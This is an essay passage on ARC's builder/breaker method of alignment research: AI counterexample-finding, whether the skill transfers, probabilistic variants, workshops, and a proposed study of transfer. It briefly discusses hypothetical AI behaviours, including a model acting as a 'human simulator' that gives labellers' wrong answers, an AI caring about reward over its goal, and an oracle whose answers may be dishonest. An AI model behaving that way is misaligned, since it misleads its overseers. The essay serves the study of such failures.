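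A breaker should find the zero suspicious. If somebody tests the network on N random lists, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about

√(0.953 × 0.047 / N),

which is 0.0002 for a million lists. A calculation that didn't use those lists should therefore disagree with the measurement in about the fourth decimal place. Reliable agreement to six places would take more than 100 billion lists. The likeliest explanation is that both numbers come from the same lists, so the tool has sorted the errors it observed into categories and hasn't predicted how many there would be. Anyone who has learned what ARC means by a mechanistic estimate could ask about this in a minute.

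### Can AI take over the breaker's job?

In August 2026, it looked plausible that language models were especially good at finding counterexamples. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) noted that AI had solved almost all of its most famous problems by finding a counterexample, not a proof. If models did have this strength, ARC might reasonably stop training people to find counterexamples and have them concentrate on building algorithms.

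Later counts don't support the idea. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) looked at the 300 most-discussed open problems in mathematics and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in OpenAI's release, 21% (78 of 372). The two counts aren't independent, since the release was part of the wave that djbinder was measuring. In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open conjecture.

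But these are shares of what AI solved, so they don't show how good it is at finding a counterexample when one exists. AI is producing far more results of every kind. According to djbinder, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were solved in six months, while the previous record was four in a year. If the same shares applied to those problems, there would be about six counterexamples in those six months, compared with one in the best earlier year. So AI could be much better than people at disproving conjectures even though counterexamples make up a smaller share of its results.

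It is also not always clear what counts as a counterexample. Gowers cites Ivan Vinogradov's proof that every odd number beyond some point N is a sum of three primes. Strictly speaking, N is a counterexample to the claim that beyond every point there is an odd number that isn't such a sum. Nobody describes the result that way, because all the work was in proving it for every odd number past N.

Similarly, ARC's breakers can refute one estimator with a single circuit, but refuting the matching sampling principle would take an argument much more like Vinogradov's. Experience with the first task therefore gives them limited preparation for the second.

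The problems in djbinder's count also differ from most of those a newcomer meets at ARC. They have exact statements, and many stayed unsolved through decades of attempts by experts. ARC's proposals are new and most of them fail, so counterexamples should make up a much larger part of the work there, whoever finds them. When a proposal is still informal, whoever tries to break it also has to judge whether a failure story is plausible, and a count of solved conjectures doesn't measure that judgment.

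A newcomer who can have a language model break a proposal ten times in an afternoon may learn faster than Xu could from Christiano, or may never learn to see the flaw without help. ARC hasn't published any guidance for its visitors on what they should still do by hand as part of their training.

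## Whether the skill carries over

Most people who try ARC's loop of proposing and breaking algorithms will never work there. Its value to them depends on whether outsiders can learn it from written examples, whether it works on other alignment problems, and whether it improves judgement in experimental research. The first could be true without the third, since someone could learn from "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" to break every new proposal for an honest reporter and still not know which experiment to run next.

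### Learning from written examples

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced its 2022 contest, it recommended trying to solve the vault problem in the worst case as a good way to "get into ARC's headspace". This recommendation is about understanding ARC's research rather than becoming a better researcher in general. ARC also encouraged people to ask questions, however "dumb", and said it would try to answer them all.

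Karnofsky went further in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, arguing that people would gain from entering even if ARC never hired them. He thought entrants would get better at judging how hard alignment is and whom to trust about it, and that those who recruit alignment researchers would also learn what the work involves.

Karnofsky thought the problem suited beginners because there was little earlier research to read, and the report contained several examples of moves by each side, so an entrant only had to make the next one. He also found it much easier to ask good questions when trying to solve a problem than when just reading about it. While reviewing a draft of the report, he asked why some very basic steps wouldn't solve the problem. The authors had assumed readers would see why, and they added an explanation.

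He expected most people to spend more than half their time on the contest working out the rules, and almost everyone to find it difficult and confusing. The benefits he described are mostly for people who fund, recruit or judge researchers, and these people could get them without learning to break a new algorithm.

The contest results are better evidence that outsiders can do the work, since 56 of the 197 proposals earned a prize or an honourable mention. But nobody tested the entrants beforehand, so the results don't show how much they learned from the report. One person who commented on the first winners, which the Alignment Research Center announced in early 2022, described trying many ideas that seemed to lead nowhere, but also picking up a few basics of modern machine learning.

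Another entrant, who had recently moved to Berkeley, wrote later that the main benefit was seeing the builder and breaker at work. In January and February 2022, people held weekend retreats about the problem and compared proposals over lunch and dinner. The entrant guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with it, and quite plausibly 500. A friend who came to Berkeley to work on it stayed and later joined Anthropic as a research resident.

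So these people weren't learning from written examples alone, and the retreats and dinners may have taught them as much as the report did. Some of them were also confused about the point of the exercise. The entrant heard people ask whether this was the whole alignment problem and where the predictor was supposed to come from. The entrant was never convinced by ARC's reasons for insisting on the worst case, so people can evidently learn the method without being persuaded that it is the right approach.

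### Replacing the worst case with probabilities

Most alignment researchers don't share ARC's worst-case standard, but Abram Demski, a researcher in alignment theory, argues in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the loop works without it. In his version, the builder can argue for a probabilistic conclusion, such as that a method will fail less than 1% of the time. The breaker still looks for counterexamples, but the builder can reply that one is too improbable to matter if they state the assumption that makes it improbable.

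Demski's example is a builder who claims that at least one of several coins will land heads. The breaker answers that they might all land tails. Under the worst-case standard that could be the end of the argument, but Demski would work out the probability. For ten fair coins it is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

which may be too high if a failure would be catastrophic. For billions of coins it is negligible. The breaker could then attack the assumption that the coins are independent, which was also the weak point in the argument about conditions A, B and C.

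Demski warns against dismissing a counterexample just because it is improbable, since there may be many others like it. As an invented illustration, a story with a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming true might not matter much, but with 200 independent stories like it, the chance that at least one comes true is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

He also prefers plans that don't depend on a single argument. Suppose a plan rests on three assumptions, and there are three arguments for its safety, each using a different two of them. If any one assumption turns out to be false, one argument still stands. If each assumption has an independent 90% chance of being true, a single argument holds with probability 0.9² = 0.81, while at least one of the three holds with probability

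0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

The 90% figure is made up, and Demski warns that such numbers easily become meaningless because people can always add another argument by lowering their standards.

Demski treats the loop as a cooperative game in which each player guards against a different kind of error, presumably the builder against losing good proposals and the breaker against letting bad ones through. A helpful breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar proposals as possible. If the breaker can find only fiddly technical objections, the proposal is usually promising. The players may also notice that they can't say exactly what they mean by words they keep using, such as "agent" or "optimisation". Demski thinks researchers should work on clarifying those concepts, which is the "deconfusion" in his title.

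In ARC's worst-case version, the breaker has to find a story and check that it is plausible. Demski's breaker also has to estimate how likely the story is, a skill that ARC's version exercises much less. Someone who had practised only ARC's version would probably be good at finding stories but might be quite bad at estimating their likelihood.

TurnTrout's objection that breakers treat speculative dangers as settled applies to both versions. His example was an AI rewarded for approaching a diamond. A breaker will suggest that the AI might learn to care about the reward instead of the diamond. TurnTrout would test this by taking a network already trained by imitation, finding the concepts that influence its decisions, and observing which of them the rewards strengthen.

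### An exercise for the whole problem

One published exercise applies the loop to the whole question of how humanity might survive advanced AI. Its inventor, who has also run it as a workshop, argues that scientists normally develop taste by having reality prove them wrong, and that safety researchers can't do this with AI that doesn't exist yet. The exercise is meant as a substitute:

1. Write down a plan for avoiding disaster. A paragraph is enough, and the plan can be political as well as technical. Pessimists can start with one that has a 5–10% chance of working.
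2. Take the part that seems weakest and describe in detail how it might go, for example which training methods developers use or what governments do. If the plan works only when you twist the details, you have probably found a flaw.
3. Look for one or two flaws that really sink the plan, and leave out the far-fetched ones. Show the plan to other people, since anyone can devise a plan that they can't break themselves.
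4. Repair the plan and go back to the second step. If nobody can repair it, or it now depends on dozens of things going right, start again with a new one.

In the exercise's example, the builder proposes an "oracle", an AI that makes predictions but takes no actions. The breaker asks what anyone would do with it, since a safe oracle won't prevent the disaster if a rival company builds an AI that does take actions six months later. The builder then suggests asking the oracle which research programmes are dangerous and how to persuade other companies to stop them. The next breaker could ask how anyone would know that the oracle's answers were honest, which is the same problem as in the vault example.

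A round of breaking ends when the participant becomes much more pessimistic about the plan. Participants who go several rounds without changing their minds or learning anything are told to suspect that they never believed in the plan, or never believed in the flaws. This is sensible advice for keeping people honest, but it doesn't show whether their judgement is improving, because a participant can complete a round by wrongly turning against a good plan.

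John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, ran workshops at MATS that used a similar exercise called the Alignment Game Tree. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* is a participant's account of six weeks of these workshops. One person listed as many alignment proposals as possible, others wrote objections underneath, and the first person tried to fix the problems they raised. The participant found that doing this quickly requires already knowing the proposals and their weaknesses. When the group repeated the exercise in the fifth week, it looked for failures that recurred across proposals, which Wentworth considers the core problems.

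Wentworth's comments on the account suggest that an exercise that suits ARC's visitors may not suit everyone else. He had run his workshop on making conjectures before, and when he ran it again with aspiring alignment researchers who had been selected differently, the later group needed very different things. Many of them defined an intuitive concept precisely but never made any claim about it.

### Turning objections into experiments

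Some people think that too much practice at breaking proposals could make newcomers worse at experimental research. Somebody in a forum discussion imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on the vault problem for a few months, realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, one of the methods that Christiano's loop had rejected, gets some small results, and feels he is making progress. The story implies that Alice has learned more.

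A critic replied that nobody has proved either approach can't work, so Alice may have stopped at the first apparent hurdle. If everybody did that, nobody would find out whether the hurdle can be overcome. Researchers who kept working on debate later found that more persuasive AI debaters led to more truthful answers, which the critic counts as progress. The critic still wants more people to learn the builder-breaker game, but thinks the skill the field lacks most is turning the game's moves into experiments on the most capable models.

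The two sides are partly judging different things. Christiano objected that debate can't reach some of what a network knows, so it won't be enough by itself in every plausible case. The later results don't refute this objection, which still allows for debate to be useful. A newcomer who wants methods for the likelier cases but keeps ARC's standard, that a method must work in every plausible case, will reject useful methods.

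It isn't always obvious how to turn an objection into an experiment, as the physicist in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* found with the vault problem. A researcher could train a model to answer questions about pictures, using labels from people who can see only half of each picture, and then test it on pictures where the hidden half changes the answer. If the model gives the labellers' wrong answers, it is behaving like a human simulator. The breaker's argument establishes only that this could happen, while the experiment would measure how often it does and which changes to the training make it rarer.

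A breaker's habits might well help with such work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well people and AI models design machine learning experiments. In the transcripts they reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. These researchers were in effect looking for a counterexample to their own results. But Jaffe and Sherburn didn't ask where the researchers had learned to do this, and there is no reason to think it was from ARC.

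The MATS participant had more trouble with experiments than with theory. Asked to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits and then analyse how its behaviour depended on its weights, the participant didn't get far, and came away preferring theory and writing. This is only weak evidence against transfer, because the participant seems to have struggled largely with linear algebra, and Wentworth hadn't recorded his lectures on it in time. Another of his exercises came closer to connecting the two skills. Participants read summaries of published experiments and explained how each might fail to measure what its authors thought it measured.

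### Volunteers and missing comparisons

Almost everyone in these accounts chose to take part, and ARC selects people who like this kind of work and are already good at it. Contest entrants and workshop participants who got nothing out of it had less reason to write about it afterwards. Karnofsky was on ARC's board and openly trying to get more people to enter the contest.

Nobody appears to have compared people who practised proposing and breaking algorithms with similar people who spent the same time on something else. The person who picked up some machine learning from the contest might have learned more from an ordinary course. David Matolcsi used the skill to criticize ARC's whole agenda after a year there, but he may have been just as good at finding flaws when he arrived.

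### Where intuition becomes reliable

Without a comparison group, we can still ask whether the loop gives people the conditions they need to develop good intuition. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein tried to settle their disagreement about this in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein had studied firefighters whose intuition was very good. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and that people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

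Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, because there are usually signs that a building will collapse or that a baby is getting sick, and they soon find out if they were right. Experts who make long-term political forecasts don't, and their forecasts have proved no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, probably because the events are too complex for anyone to predict. People can still develop expertise when chance affects the results. Poker players, for example, can learn which bets are favourable even though they will lose some of them.

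ARC's work includes tasks where people find out very often that they are wrong and tasks where they rarely do. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, each team in the 2026 contest could submit up to 50 entries a day, so contestants could discover their mistakes far more often than most theorists do.

| Task | Reliable patterns to learn? | When the learner finds out |
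|---|---|---|
| Breaking a toy circuit | Yes, the rules are exact | Within minutes, by calculation |
| Estimating the output of a random network | Yes, although chance plays a part | Within a day or so, from a score |
| Breaking a new proposal for the vault | Some, since old counterexamples recur | After days or weeks, from other people |
| Judging whether a story about future AI is plausible | Unknown | Perhaps after years, perhaps never |

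Practice on toy circuits should therefore produce real skill at toy circuits, but Kahneman and Klein found that skill often doesn't carry over to tasks where one would expect it to. Auditors who are expert at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. A researcher who has broken hundreds of circuits could feel just as confident judging a story of an AI takeover without being any good at it, and wouldn't necessarily notice, because confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct.

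Kahneman and Klein point out that people's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together rather than on how good it is, which is a particular problem for failure stories. Christiano tests a story by adding detail and checking that it stays consistent. That is a reasonable way to find out whether something *could* happen, which is all the worst-case standard requires. But each added detail makes the story less likely to be true while making it feel more convincing. In Demski's version, where probability matters, the same habit could lead people to overestimate how likely a story is.

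Feedback from experienced colleagues can only partly make up for the missing feedback from reality. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. The researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when researchers had discussed their disagreements in pairs and only strongly felt judgements were counted. Baig and colleagues compared each pair's judgements with those of a different pair, so the agreement wasn't just due to people giving in to their partners.

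Low agreement doesn't mean that the researchers had no judgement at all. If two people are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 53% when p is about 62%. A newcomer could learn something from such a mentor, but only slowly, because the mentor would be wrong more than a third of the time. The newcomer might also learn to predict what the mentor will say rather than what is true. ARC's researchers should recognise this problem from their distinction between the human simulator and the direct translator.

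Researchers can still benefit from the loop even if it doesn't improve their intuition. Kahneman and Klein recommend a similar procedure called a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. People think of more criticisms when they are told that the failure is certain, and the exercise makes it easier to voice doubts about a plan the organisation has committed to. Telling failure stories probably helps in the same way.

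### A study that could measure transfer

Researchers could test whether proposing and breaking algorithms teaches anything that carries over. They would recruit people with technical degrees who have never practised it, test them, and randomly assign them to three groups. For 30 hours, one group would propose and break algorithms, another would read and discuss the same algorithms with the counterexamples supplied, and the third would run small machine learning experiments. Everyone would then take three new tests.

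| Claim | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can learn the loop | Unfamiliar toy algorithms, some flawed and some sound | Flaws found, and sound algorithms wrongly rejected |
| It works on other alignment problems | Writing and criticising proposals on topics outside the training | Marks from judges who don't know who was in which group |
| It improves experimental judgement | Pairs of research ideas that somebody has already tried | How often people pick the one that worked better |

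The sound algorithms are essential. If 15 out of 20 algorithms were flawed, a participant who rejected all 20 would be right 75% of the time and would have learned the bad habit that critics worry about. The judges should also include people who dislike ARC's approach, or the study might only measure how well participants had learned to sound like ARC.

For the test of experimental judgement, the researchers could borrow from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), in which 25 experts predicted the winner in 45 pairs of ideas about language processing. Known results are a better standard here than expert opinion because judgements of a research idea can change when somebody carries it out, as *rTaste* (2026) points out.

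The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose each person judges 40 pairs and people's underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Adding the luck of the draw brings the standard deviation of their scores to about 9.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement at the usual level of significance, each group would need about

2 × 2.8² × 9.4² / 5² ≈ 55 people.

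With only five people per group, the true difference would have to be about 17 points. ARC probably couldn't run this study on its own visitors.

TasteVal has a more realistic test, in which people design a series of experiments and an AI model writes the code, so programming skill matters less. But each human attempt cost an average of $9,123, and 165 of them would cost about $1.5 million. Jaffe and Sherburn also give participants the problem to solve, as do the makers of nearly every other test of this kind. To learn whether the loop helps people choose problems, somebody would have to follow the participants for years and see what became of the problems they chose.

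By then AI might have changed which skills are worth training. The best model on TasteVal, Opus 5.5, already designs experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. But when Baig and colleagues had models compare safety proposals, the best one agreed with the researchers' verdicts only 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. It would make sense to test participants both with and without AI help, since the training might improve only the decisions they still make better than a model.
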